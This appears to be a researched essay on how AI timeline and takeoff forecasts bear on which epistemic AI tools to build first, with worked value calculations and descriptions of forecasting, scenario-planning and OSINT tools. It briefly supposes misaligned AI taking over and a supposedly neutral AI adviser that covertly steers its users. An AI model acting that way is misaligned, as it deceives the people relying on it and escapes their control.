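# How AI timelines and takeoff speed change which epistemic AI tools to build first

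## Epistemic AI tools, AI timelines and takeoff

Epistemic AI tools are meant to improve what people know, foresee or decide. Examples include a program that estimates the odds of a war next year and a browser feature that traces a statistic to its original study. Many advocates of these tools expect AI to change the world on a large scale, and they want governments, companies and voters to have better help with the decisions that follow. Money and skilled builders are scarce, so advocates have to choose which tools to build first. That choice depends partly on when they expect very capable AI to arrive and how quickly they expect it to improve after that.

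### The tools and who uses them

*Design sketches for a more sensible world*, which the research organisation Forethought helped produce, catalogues tools that its writers think near-term AI could make possible. They compare humanity's present approach to AI to landing on an unknown planet and opening the airlock without knowing whether there is air outside. The catalogue groups the tools by what they do, but sorting them by who uses them and how soon they could matter is more useful for deciding what to build first.

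Some tools serve the few people who make large strategic decisions, such as ministers and heads of AI companies, and the staff who brief them. If a minister were thinking of restricting chip exports, an adviser could type a question into a forecasting service and get back the odds that a rival country will make its own advanced chips by 2030. The catalogue's target is odds as good as those of a superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record of predicting world events. A scenario planner would work through what might follow from the restriction. Automated analysis of public information, such as satellite pictures and planning documents, could work out how many data centres the rival is building. Such a tool can matter soon after it works, because one adviser with access is enough to bring it into a decision.

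Other tools are for everybody. A context note under a video of a flood might tell viewers that the flood happened ten years ago. Reliability tracking would show how accurate a politician's past statements on a topic turned out to be, and attach a warning to a bad record. With provenance tracing, a reader could click on a chart and see which dataset it came from and how robust the data are. Public records of false claims also give commentators a reason to be honest, but only once a large audience looks at them, which probably takes years.

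AI for philosophy and other conceptual research is likely to mature more slowly still. An example would be an assistant that looks for hidden premises in an argument about whether digital minds can suffer. Developers can check a forecast against what happens and a quotation against its source, but they have no comparable way to check whether an argument about digital suffering is sound, so they lack a clear signal to train and test against. *Design sketches* does not include a tool of this kind; its closest entry is a Socratic coach that helps people think through tricky situations of their own.

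The classes overlap. For instance, *Design sketches* says good forecasts should be available to everyone, and an assistant built for philosophers might end up informing a government.

### What a timeline counts down to

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability or effect. People often shorten it to one year, usually the median, the date with half the probability on either side. They also often leave out the level, so two forecasts that seem to disagree may be about different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several events that people have in mind, which could be years apart: the first AI system with some particular ability, the first large effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

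In *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay from spring 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord sets the threshold for transformative AI at changes to civilisation. AI meets it when it could take over from humanity if its goals were misaligned with human ones, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord adds "Something like that", and defends the vagueness by comparing it to hikers climbing into a cloud, who can't name the step at which they entered it but still found the idea of the cloud useful when planning their route. Ord chose this threshold because plans that produce results after such changes are likely to be seriously disrupted.

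A post in the newsletter Multiplier proposes a different default, the time "when the most important decisions will get made". Those decisions are spread over the years before and after any technical milestone, and some have probably been made already. This critical period is the natural thing to forecast for epistemic tools, because a tool can't improve decisions that have already been made.

### Takeoff

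Takeoff is the advance from AI that can automate AI research to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff would take months, and a slow one years or decades. Takeoff could be fast because of a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research more quickly.

AI could automate research early and still take off slowly, or do so late and take off fast. If AI learns to do all of a laboratory's research in 2027, but the experiments need more chips than anyone can make, progress to superhuman ability might then take a decade. If one missing idea instead holds automation back until 2045, whoever finds it could run it on chips accumulated over two decades, and superhuman ability might follow within months.

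One piece of evidence can bear unequally on AI timelines and takeoff, as a recent case shows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

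Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took this as a strong reason to expect the automation of AI research sooner, because AI was already better at research than Davidson had realised and was improving faster. But it was only a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after automation until AI is superintelligent. An intelligence explosion requires three things. First, better AI has to supply more research labour, and recent experience suggests that it does. Second, that labour has to produce more research overall, even if computing power for experiments stays fixed. Davidson's view on this changed little, because a doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power refutes the strongest sceptics, but a shortage may still hold back research later. Third, more research has to yield better AI. Davidson became somewhat more confident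 of this, because part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier.

People who seem to disagree about dates may also be disagreeing about takeoff. On 27 November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil traces their main disagreement to the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI working with a fixed stock of chips could improve itself so efficiently that it makes ten years of progress in about six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years and believes Kokotajlo's estimate is above 50%. Any predicted date for superintelligence depends on a takeoff forecast, because it is the date of automation plus the length of the takeoff.

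Still, most forecasters expect late arrival and slow takeoff to go together. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives two reasons. First, several feedback loops could drive the advance (better software, better chip design, more chip factories), and the quick ones will probably be automated early, so an early takeoff would depend mostly on software, while a late one would depend more on building factories. Second, if each gain in intelligence is hard, costly or slow to achieve, AI will take longer to automate research and will also advance more slowly from there.

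The second argument depends on what the obstacle is. High costs at every step would slow AI progress both before and after automation, whereas a single missing idea would slow it only until someone had that idea. The correlation is therefore only a tendency, so timelines and takeoff speed still need separate estimates. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, builds this tendency into his numbers in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. If automation came early, he would expect a shorter gap before AI surpassed the top human experts.

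### Where the forecasts stand in late 2026

Forecasts of when AI will reach major coding milestones changed substantially within twelve months. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, the group was moving its forecasts earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

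Before METR's report, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would exist before 2029. This means AI good enough that a company would rather keep its automated researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

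Other forecasters use other milestones. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, defines "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. In a late 2025 interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, he gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Full AGI, which would cover the whole range of human cognition, including coming up with new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later, as The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports. Greenblatt distinguishes "parity", where a company would do better to fire everyone in AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020, from full automation, where firing them would slow the work by only about 5%.

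| Forecaster | Event | Estimate | Made | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 | Late 2025 | The Decoder |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 | November 2026 | Patel |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | November 2026 | Patel |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research | About 26% by the end of 2028 | Spring 2026 | Redwood Research |
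| Ryan Greenblatt | Parity in AI research | 30% by the end of 2028; median early 2031 | Spring 2026 | Redwood Research |
| Toby Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away | Spring 2026 | Forethought |
| Ege Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | November 2026 | Patel |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | November 2026 | Patel |

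Legg and Erdil disagree by less than the gap between 2028 and 2040, because Legg's date is for an agent with ordinary human abilities, which falls well short of the full automation Erdil is forecasting. Legg's, Greenblatt's and Ord's figures predate METR's report. Erdil's median has also come down from 2045, which Ord's essay still quotes for the full automation of remote work.

The medians also don't show how wide the distributions are. In the spring Kokotajlo, who many people think is confidently predicting 2027, gave a distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028, but with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker concluding from this that Kokotajlo has no idea when such AI will arrive, and thinks that is a better summary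 than "four years". The November forecasts are earlier but still wide. A 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work arrives before 2028 leaves a 35–65% chance that it arrives later or never.

Larger panels give later dates. In *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050. The bar was high, because AI would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, and more than half of the panel would have to agree that AGI existed. There is some reason to think this date is too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd found that AI experts underestimated the previous 18 months of progress and superforecasters underestimated it by more, while AI company leaders were a little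 too optimistic. However, accuracy over 18 months is only a rough guide to accuracy over 20 years.

It is harder to say how much to rely on the November shift. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence allowed several interpretations. Simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, but they published in haste and could not firmly explain why their earlier model had missed the acceleration. Even Kokotajlo's version of that model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it will compound is also the open question about takeoff.

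Mowshowitz, who thinks people should have shortened their timelines months earlier, still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. An older caution, which Wiblin raised in July in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, also still holds. He pointed out that AI companies have made the fastest progress in coding, where a computer can check results automatically, and that the messier parts of AI research could lag by many years.

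A funder who accepts Kokotajlo's odds may have about a year before AI research is automated. One who accepts Erdil's sees a 20% chance of something similar by 2029 and a 50% chance that full automation won't arrive until 2040 or later. Both might be considering the same proposals: a forecasting service for ministers, provenance tracing for newspaper readers, and an assistant for philosophers. Each has to decide which tool should come first, given the forecast they accept.

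## How a forecast turns into a ranking of tools

To choose a first project, each funder needs a forecast and also needs to know when the important decisions will fall, how much an extra month of work achieves in each period, and what a given tool could do by the time of those decisions. People who argue about what to build first usually have views on all of this, but often state only the dates.

### The calculation

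A single sum brings these views together. It splits the future into periods, multiplies three numbers for each period, and adds up the products:

> Value of a tool = sum over periods of (share of important decisions in the period) × (leverage in the period) × (benefit of the tool if the decisions fall then)

In symbols, V = Σ Dₜ × Lₜ × Bₜ, where t stands for the period.

The shares, D, come from the forecast and add up to 100%. Leverage, L, is how much good a given effort does if the decisions come in that period. Only its relative size matters. If leverage is 3 in one period and 1 in another, a month of work counts three times as much in the first. Within a period, leverage is the same for every tool, and it is higher when, for example, few other people are working on the problem.

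Each tool has its own benefit, B, which is how much better decisions in a given period would go if somebody started building the tool now than if nobody did. B can be in any units, as long as every tool is measured on the same scale.

Forethought's note on short timelines uses a version with two factors. It multiplies the probability of a scenario by the expected impact of a strategy in that scenario, which it calls "leverage". This second factor covers both L and B. Keeping L and B separate makes it easier to compare two tools within one period, but also makes it easy to count something twice. If a forecasting assistant gets a high benefit score because nobody else is building one, the same neglect shouldn't also raise the leverage.

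In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney accepts that people should in theory weight an action's impact under each timeline by that timeline's likelihood. As a shortcut, Delaney suggests planning for timelines at roughly the 30th percentile, somewhat earlier than the median. This is convenient, but it doesn't show how a tool's benefit changes if timelines turn out shorter or longer.

### Why the benefit changes over time

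Payoff delay lowers a tool's benefit in early periods. Before a forecasting assistant can affect a decision on chip exports, its developers have to build and test it, a ministry has to allow it on official computers, and an adviser has to consult it before the minister decides. How long this takes is disputed. Suppose a team starts in December 2026 on a tool with a payoff delay of three years. However good the tool is, it would not help with any decision until December 2029. It would therefore have no benefit before 2029, and if decisions are spread evenly over 2029–2032, it would also lose about a quarter of its benefit in that period.

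A tool whose usefulness doesn't last brings less benefit in late periods. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) expects much of the work that quickly improves AI's forecasting and reasoning to stop mattering after a couple of years. One reason is the "bitter lesson", AI researchers' observation that methods relying on more computing power tend to overtake methods that build in human knowledge. A developer might spend a year writing out the steps a model should follow to make a forecast, only for the next model to do better without them. The other reason is that AI companies have strong incentives to solve some of the same problems and far more money to spend on them.

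Both reasons matter because the benefit of funding a tool is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened anyway. If a company was going to release an equally good forecasting assistant in 2029, a charity that funds one in 2027 makes it available two years earlier but adds little after that. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that the possible speed-up may be only weeks or months for the applications with the most obvious commercial value, but could be many months or even years for those that are harder to imagine or less profitable.

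A small speed-up can still be worthwhile. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes two ways this could happen. In one, the speed-up fades quickly but comes at a crucial time. A two-year lead is very valuable if half of the important decisions fall within those two years. In the other, the speed-up lasts, perhaps because early progress makes later progress easier. In the sum, the first project has a large benefit in one heavily weighted period, and the second has a moderate benefit in many periods.

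Some of a project's benefits can also fade while others last. According to Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, once AI does most of the research and development, anyone willing to spend enough on computing power will be able to build strong epistemic tools quickly. That would make the code of a hand-built tool from 2027 easy to replace. But people tend to adopt tools they trust and to trust tools that many others have adopted, so the tool's reputation might last longer than its code. A score for the tool's benefit in 2035 has to include both its code and its reputation.

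### Counting decisions instead of capabilities

The shares of important decisions are less familiar than the dates in most AI forecasts. They come from Trevor Levin's *Timelines to what?* (2026), the Multiplier post that proposed counting down to decisions. Levin shows why they matter with a career example. Someone who wants to work on AI policy could take an entry-level job in January 2027, or first spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective in each later year. The advantage of the degree disappears after 2036.

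Suppose this person plans around one date for transformative AI, the end of 2033. Without the degree, they would work for seven years. With it, they would work for five years at 1.4 times the effect, which is equivalent to seven years without it, so the options tie. When Levin replaces the single date with a probability distribution, the degree comes out slightly ahead.

Using the distribution still means treating the arrival of transformative AI as a deadline after which nothing counts. Levin objects that people will still face important decisions after that. If humanity survives the development of AI that could cause human extinction, people will have to decide how to use AI to improve or expand civilisation.

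In conversation with Levin, Ryan Greenblatt endorsed something like 15% of decision importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after 2036. These weights run later than Greenblatt's capabilities forecast, which by Levin's rough account gives a 50% chance of full automation of AI research by March 2031. If importance is spread evenly within each period, the decision weights don't reach 50% until about the end of 2034.

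With these weights, getting the degree first scores higher than going straight to work. Going straight to work covers 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of decision importance by the end of 2036. Getting the degree first loses the 15 points before 2029 but raises the other 45 by 40%, to 63.

Levin then adjusts for leverage, reasoning that if AI comes soon, fewer people will be working on the problem and it is easier to predict who will build AI and how. Compared with worlds where the decisions come in 2029–2036, work counts three times as much if they come before 2029 and a third as much if they come after 2036. Multiplying the shares by these weights gives a total slightly above 100, so Levin scales them back to 100.

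| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Product | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

Levin calls the result a DIAL distribution, for "Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage". Under this distribution, going straight to work covers 87 points and the degree only about 60, which reverses the career advice.

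The multipliers affect the result most, because they raise the weight of the years before 2029 ninefold relative to the years after 2036. They are also the least well-supported numbers in the calculation. Levin says they could be totally wrong, and got them by "crudely repurposing" the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey that the funder Coefficient Giving ran in 2024. Levin thought the arguments for higher ratios were about as good as those for lower ones. Forethought argues that for some work, including work on how well society reasons, leverage is probably highest if AI research is automated more than ten years from now.

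The shares and multipliers also don't match, because the shares belong to calendar periods and the multipliers to kinds of world. If AI automates research in 2028, governments will still face important decisions in 2031, but the table gives those decisions a leverage of 1 even though AI came early. A more exact calculation would spread each scenario's decisions over the years and score the tool in each year of each scenario. Whether the 2031 decisions should then get a leverage of 3 depends on why leverage is high when AI comes early. If it is high because few people had time to prepare, some of the advantage might last past 2028. If it is high because few people are working on the problem when decisions are made, the advantage would probably be gone by 2031, because everyone would be paying attention by then.

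Greenblatt's weights also date from June 2026 or earlier, before METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to expect automation sooner. They are more useful as an illustration than as a current forecast.

### Two tools and one forecast

A reader of Delaney's post suggested a grid with possible projects, including AI tools for epistemics, down the side, timelines along the top, and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. Two rows of a similar grid, with invented benefit scores, are enough to show how the sum works.

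One row describes a quick forecasting assistant for officials. A small team could have it in use within a year, but better models and richer companies would soon make it redundant. The other row describes a public system that tracks how reliable politicians and commentators have been. It needs years to build up records and an audience, but it stays useful after that.

| Invented benefit scores | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
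|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting assistant | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Public reliability system | 1 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

With Greenblatt's weights and no adjustment for leverage, the assistant scores 0.15 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.20 × 1 = 2.7. The public system ranks much higher, with a score of 0.15 × 1 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.40 × 10 = 7.65.

With the leverage-adjusted shares instead, the assistant scores about 5.5 and the public system about 5.1. The assistant now ranks first, even though the assumptions about when the decisions will be made and what each tool can do are the same.

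Now suppose that takeoff is fast if AI comes early, as most forecasters expect, and that events before 2029 then move so quickly that officials and voters can make only half as much use of either tool. The assistant's early benefit drops from 10 to 5, and the public system's from 1 to 0.5. The assistant loses far more because most of its value was in those years, so the public system ranks first again.

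| Assumptions | Forecasting assistant | Public reliability system |
|---|---|---|
| Decision shares only | 2.7 | 7.65 |
| With leverage | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| With leverage, and benefits before 2029 halved | 3.3 | 4.9 |

The assistant's lead in the middle row is fragile. The two tools tie when the multiplier for the years before 2029 is about 2.7, so the public system would win if it were 2.5 instead of 3. The public system would also win if a fast takeoff reduced the early benefits by just over a tenth, or if getting the assistant into ministries took a few months longer. Few people could defend their estimates of these quantities to within 10%.

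The same forecast of when important decisions will be made can therefore support either ranking. Two funders could both accept Greenblatt's weights and do the arithmetic correctly, but one would fund the assistant after adjusting for leverage, while the other would make no adjustment and fund the public system. Different forecasts can also support the same ranking. A funder who expects the critical period much sooner than Greenblatt does might put 40% of decision importance before 2029 and shrink the later shares in proportion. Without adjusting for leverage, that funder would still choose the public system, by 5.7 to 4.8.

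The ranking still depends on the forecast. If 25% of decision importance fell before 2029 instead of 15%, the assistant would lead by 6.8 to 4.0 with leverage, and would stay just ahead, at 3.8 to 3.7, even if a fast takeoff halved the early benefits. A planner using Delaney's shortcut would look only at 2029–2032, the period containing the 30th percentile of Greenblatt's weights. The public system leads by 6 to 4 in that period, so the planner would choose the public system under all of these assumptions.

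Estimates from real researchers can be just as unstable. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with safety work for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years out. Nobody knew how hard either problem was, so Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work people do on it. An extra unit of work is then worth less the more work there will be in total. If later AI would get ten times as much attention, an extra month on it is worth a tenth as much. That gives a ratio:

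> Value of work on early AI ÷ value of work on later AI = (ratio of probabilities, early to later) × (ratio of how relevant today's work would be, early to later) × (ratio of total work, later to early)

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of each term from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. By these estimates, work on early AI was worth about three times as much as work on later AI, even though early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

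Cotton-Barratt's second model assumed that work done today attracts more work later, so that both fields grow exponentially. The value of joining a field then depends on how much work it has had so far, because one more person expands a smaller field by a larger percentage. The medians now give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on later AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on earlier AI. The two models used the same probabilities but reached opposite rankings. Cotton-Barratt designed them to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie somewhere between them.

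Individual researchers' estimates of the ratio of total work also varied widely, from 1.4 to 30. The first model gives a ratio of about 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every term and about 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt warned that swapping one person's estimates for another's might reverse the conclusion, and recommended more work on estimating the terms.

### What the sum leaves out

The sum scores each tool as though it were the only one being built. But the reliability system's records could improve the forecasting assistant by showing which sources had been right before, so the two together might be worth more than their scores combined. Two forecasting assistants for the same ministry would be worth less than twice as much as one. A funder with money for several projects therefore can't just pick the tools with the highest scores.

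An early tool can also make later ones more valuable by showing what is possible. Forethought suggests that impressive forecasts made by AI could persuade AI companies and governments to invest in better systems, though it is unsure how much such demonstrations would change people's minds. If they did, a tool that was obsolete within a year could still have a lasting effect, and a funder who scored it only on the decisions it informed would undervalue it.

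Misuse is harder to include. Forethought worries that somebody with an agenda could build a supposedly neutral adviser that steers its users, or use the best forecasts to gain money or power and so stay ahead of everyone else. It also worries about trust lock-in, in which people come to trust a mediocre tool early and keep relying on it after better ones exist. In principle, a harm can be scored as a negative benefit. If the forecasting assistant led to some harm of this kind and scored −5 after 2036 instead of 0, its total with leverage would fall from 5.5 to about 4.9, which would put it behind the public system.

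The harm a tool might do is hard to quantify because it depends on who else gets the tool and what they do with it. But holding back isn't clearly safer. Forethought points out that some tool will have the advantage of being first, and if the people most worried about misplaced trust don't build tools, someone else will have that advantage.

Building a tool could also change the forecast. The sum treats the shares of important decisions as fixed, but Forethought notes that some applications might bring transformative AI closer, for example if automating research in one field helped automate it in others. Forethought expects this effect to be very small for applications far from the core of AI progress, such as negotiation tools. The effect might be less clear for a research assistant for philosophers, if the methods that improved its reasoning also made it better at designing AI.

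The last omission is that the sum doesn't allow for people changing course. It can handle a tool that is useful for many years, because each period has its own benefit score. But skills, staff and reputation from one project can also carry over to the next, and a funder who chooses in 2026 can choose again in 2029. Delaney counts the ability to change course as a reason to prepare for early AI first, because people can make a new plan if they turn out to have more time than they expected, but not if they have less. Levin makes a related distinction between a master's degree, which stays useful if AI comes later than expected, and research aimed at a distant future, which depends on guesses about what that future will be like.

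The two invented tools show how much this can matter. Suppose a team builds the assistant now and starts the public system in 2029, and everything about the public system happens one period later. The combined benefits are then 10, 5, 7 and 10, which score 8.15 without leverage and 8.2 with it. In both cases, this is more than either tool scores alone. Even a funder who rejects the leverage adjustment and prefers the public system by almost three to one would do better to start with the assistant. If the team began with the public system, it would gain little by turning to the assistant in 2029, because companies would probably be offering something as good by then.

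But this assumes that the public system can wait. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) points out that some work is worth more when done early, for reasons that include growth and serial depth. Serial depth means that some steps have to happen one after another. A reliability system has a lot of it, since nobody can collect five years of checked predictions in one year by hiring more staff. If a worse system had already won the public's trust by 2029, a system that started late might never reach the benefits in its row.

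## The case for tools that decision-makers can use soon

A public reliability system will be much less useful if its builders start late, but even one started today will do little for a decision made in 2028. People who expect the decisive choices to be made within a few years therefore ask who will be using a tool by then. They care most about use by the heads of AI companies, ministers, and the advisers who brief them.

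Todd (2024), in *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently*, describes judgements that decision-makers may face, such as how likely a new AI system is to be misaligned and how releasing it would affect the economy. If AI produces a hundred years of technological progress in less than five, they will have to make some of these judgements quickly. Todd thinks that even slightly better judgements could be hugely valuable.

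Lukas Finnveden argues in Forethought's 2024 essay on AI for epistemics that the gains could be large, because very few powerful people want AI to take over and most of the risk therefore comes from "unforced errors" by people who underestimate the danger. Finnveden's own probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if people were going to have reasonable beliefs about that risk. This is a personal estimate of the effect of better beliefs, and a tool may fail to change what people believe. A company head could also believe an alarming forecast and still race a competitor.

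*Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (2025), an 80,000 Hours article by Zershaaneh Qureshi for people choosing careers, argues against waiting for AI companies to build good decision-making tools. The companies will probably build them eventually, but perhaps only after AGI, when it could be too late for the tools to help avoid a catastrophe.

### How the tools would work

The part of Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on "strategic awareness" describes how three such tools could work.

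Suppose an adviser asks a forecasting system whether a rival country will catch up in AI chips. "Catch up" is too vague for an answer to be scored, so the system first proposes checkable versions of the question, such as whether a company there will sell a chip of a stated performance by the end of 2030. The adviser picks a few. For each one, a specialised forecasting model looks up comparable cases, such as how long other countries took to master earlier chips. It then searches for evidence about this case, perhaps including private data from the adviser's ministry, and estimates a probability. The system then explains the results and how the checkable questions differ from what the adviser wanted to know. It could also warn the adviser if its record on such questions is poor.

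Companies already sell something close to this. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a trial in which a system from the company FutureSearch forecast whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, the system estimated a 7% chance, gave its reasons and cited 212 sources. A system from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. Nobody will know until 2040 whether any of them was right, but an adviser could use the AI system before a meeting that afternoon, while hiring a team of human superforecasters would have taken weeks and cost thousands of dollars.

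A single probability is of limited use to a minister who has to choose between options. With a scenario planner, the minister's staff would describe a situation and a proposed action, such as a ban on chip exports. The planner would prompt them for missing details and identify the actors and forces that matter, perhaps the rival government, the chip makers and allies who might refuse to join the ban. It would then simulate events step by step, with AI models playing the actors, as in a war game, and a "game master" model determining the consequences. After hundreds of runs, the planner would report how often each main outcome occurred and which moments were decisive. The staff could then change the proposed action and run the simulation again.

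The results depend heavily on the game master. If it wrongly has allies always go along with a ban, every run will contain the same mistake, and hundreds of runs will only make the result look more solid. Developers can test a planner on historical cases, but they can't check a scenario about 2030 until then.

The adviser could instead ask the forecasting system for two conditional forecasts, one assuming the ban and one assuming no ban. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Nobody has yet shown that they have caught up. Even accurate conditional forecasts can mislead, because governments are more likely to ban exports to a rival that is already making fast progress. The rival might therefore succeed more often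 in futures with a ban, even if the ban slows it down.

Automating a scenario exercise could also remove part of its value. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, points out that a good exercise makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together. A minister who reads only the finished report misses this. *Bloomberg Terminals for the rest of us* similarly says that models influence decision-makers most when the decision-makers build them. An automated planner might therefore do more good if it required officials to choose the actors and argue about the assumptions. But this would take more of the officials' time, and people with short timelines expect them to have little to spare.

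Automated OSINT (open-source intelligence, the analysis of public information) would help decision-makers understand the present. The tool would keep a database of facts about organisations and people, and earlier conclusions about their aims. If the rival announced a new power station, an analysis engine would compare the news with the database. It might find that a chip company had just bought the land next door, and suggest that the station was for a factory. A summariser would then pick out the few points the adviser needs. Forethought suggests starting with one subject, such as frontier technology, and asking experts how they work.

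A commercial product already does a narrower version of this job. Intelligence Online's *IA prédictive* (2026) reports that in late October the American firm Redpoint Advisors launched Rift, a tool that analyses local data to estimate the risk of conflict and protests in a given country. Public data are limited, however, because the most important facts are often secret, and a government that knows others are using such tools has more reason to choose carefully what it reveals.

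### Who would get them first

Forethought expects the main early users to be governments, companies and other organisations. People need time to get the most out of these tools, and each answer may take a lot of computing power, so the tools suit organisations with staff and a budget better than individuals with occasional questions. The public would benefit indirectly at first, for instance from news articles that draw on automated analysis.

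Organisations can be hard to sell to, because even a tool that would help a whole ministry needs someone inside it to risk their reputation on it. Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, often worries about whether anyone will use such tools. On a podcast, Vaintrob suggested building for particular decision-makers, such as people trying to keep up with a fast-moving field. The host gave the example of a government early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which might have learned sooner that ventilation mattered if it had had AI advisers it trusted. Vaintrob added that even partisan advisers could have been a massive improvement, since no party benefits from the deaths of its voters.

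Parties and governments don't always share such a clear interest, and tools that go to powerful organisations first could make them more powerful. Forethought accepts that these tools might help unsavoury actors as much as they help society at large, or more. If answers kept improving with more computing power, the richest users would gain most.

80,000 Hours guesses that truly malicious actors are rare and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or a failure to cooperate, so better tools should usually help. That argument is less reassuring when only a few organisations have the tools, because even a government that isn't malicious can use its exclusive access to gain an advantage over its opposition.

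Finnveden proposes that if the tools are powerful enough, AI companies, governments and opposition parties should get them at about the same time, so that each can check the others. Software is easy to copy, so this need not cause much delay. But an opposition party probably couldn't afford as much computing power as a ministry, so someone else would have to pay the difference. A funder who wants to help ministers quickly should budget for this from the start.

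Another problem is that most AI forecasters are adapted versions of models such as ChatGPT or Claude, so a minister deciding whether to restrict an AI company might be relying on that company's own model for advice. Harford calls the prospect of accurate forecasts from systems controlled by the world's most powerful companies "not wholly reassuring", because people often use predictions to shape the future as well as to describe it.

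### Why a few months could matter

A charity may bring a tool forward by only a few months, but Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, March 2025) argues that this could be enough to matter.

Part of their argument is that when AI advances quickly, a lead of a few months is a large lead in capability. A ministry that takes nine months to approve each new model is always nine months behind. If AI progress doubles in speed, the same delay leaves it twice as far behind in capability.

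Delays from security checks and staff training last a certain number of months however fast AI improves, so removing them gains more when progress is faster. A technical lead, by contrast, can shrink when progress is faster. In November 2026, Alexander put general models about six months behind specialised forecasters. If the specialised systems are better by a fixed amount, general models improving twice as fast would close the gap in three months. People with short timelines therefore have a reason to work on adoption as well as accuracy. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's suggestions include better interfaces, privacy technology, a brand that people trust, and help for key institutions to get ready.

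Small speed-ups could also change the order in which capabilities arrive. For example, 80,000 Hours suggests that if tools for verifying compliance with agreements came a few months earlier, AI companies and governments might settle critical safety commitments before anyone develops dangerous AI systems. Such speed-ups are often possible because products can lag well behind the technology they depend on. Researchers had proved the technology behind mRNA vaccines by the mid-2000s, but the COVID-19 vaccines arrived only in late 2020.

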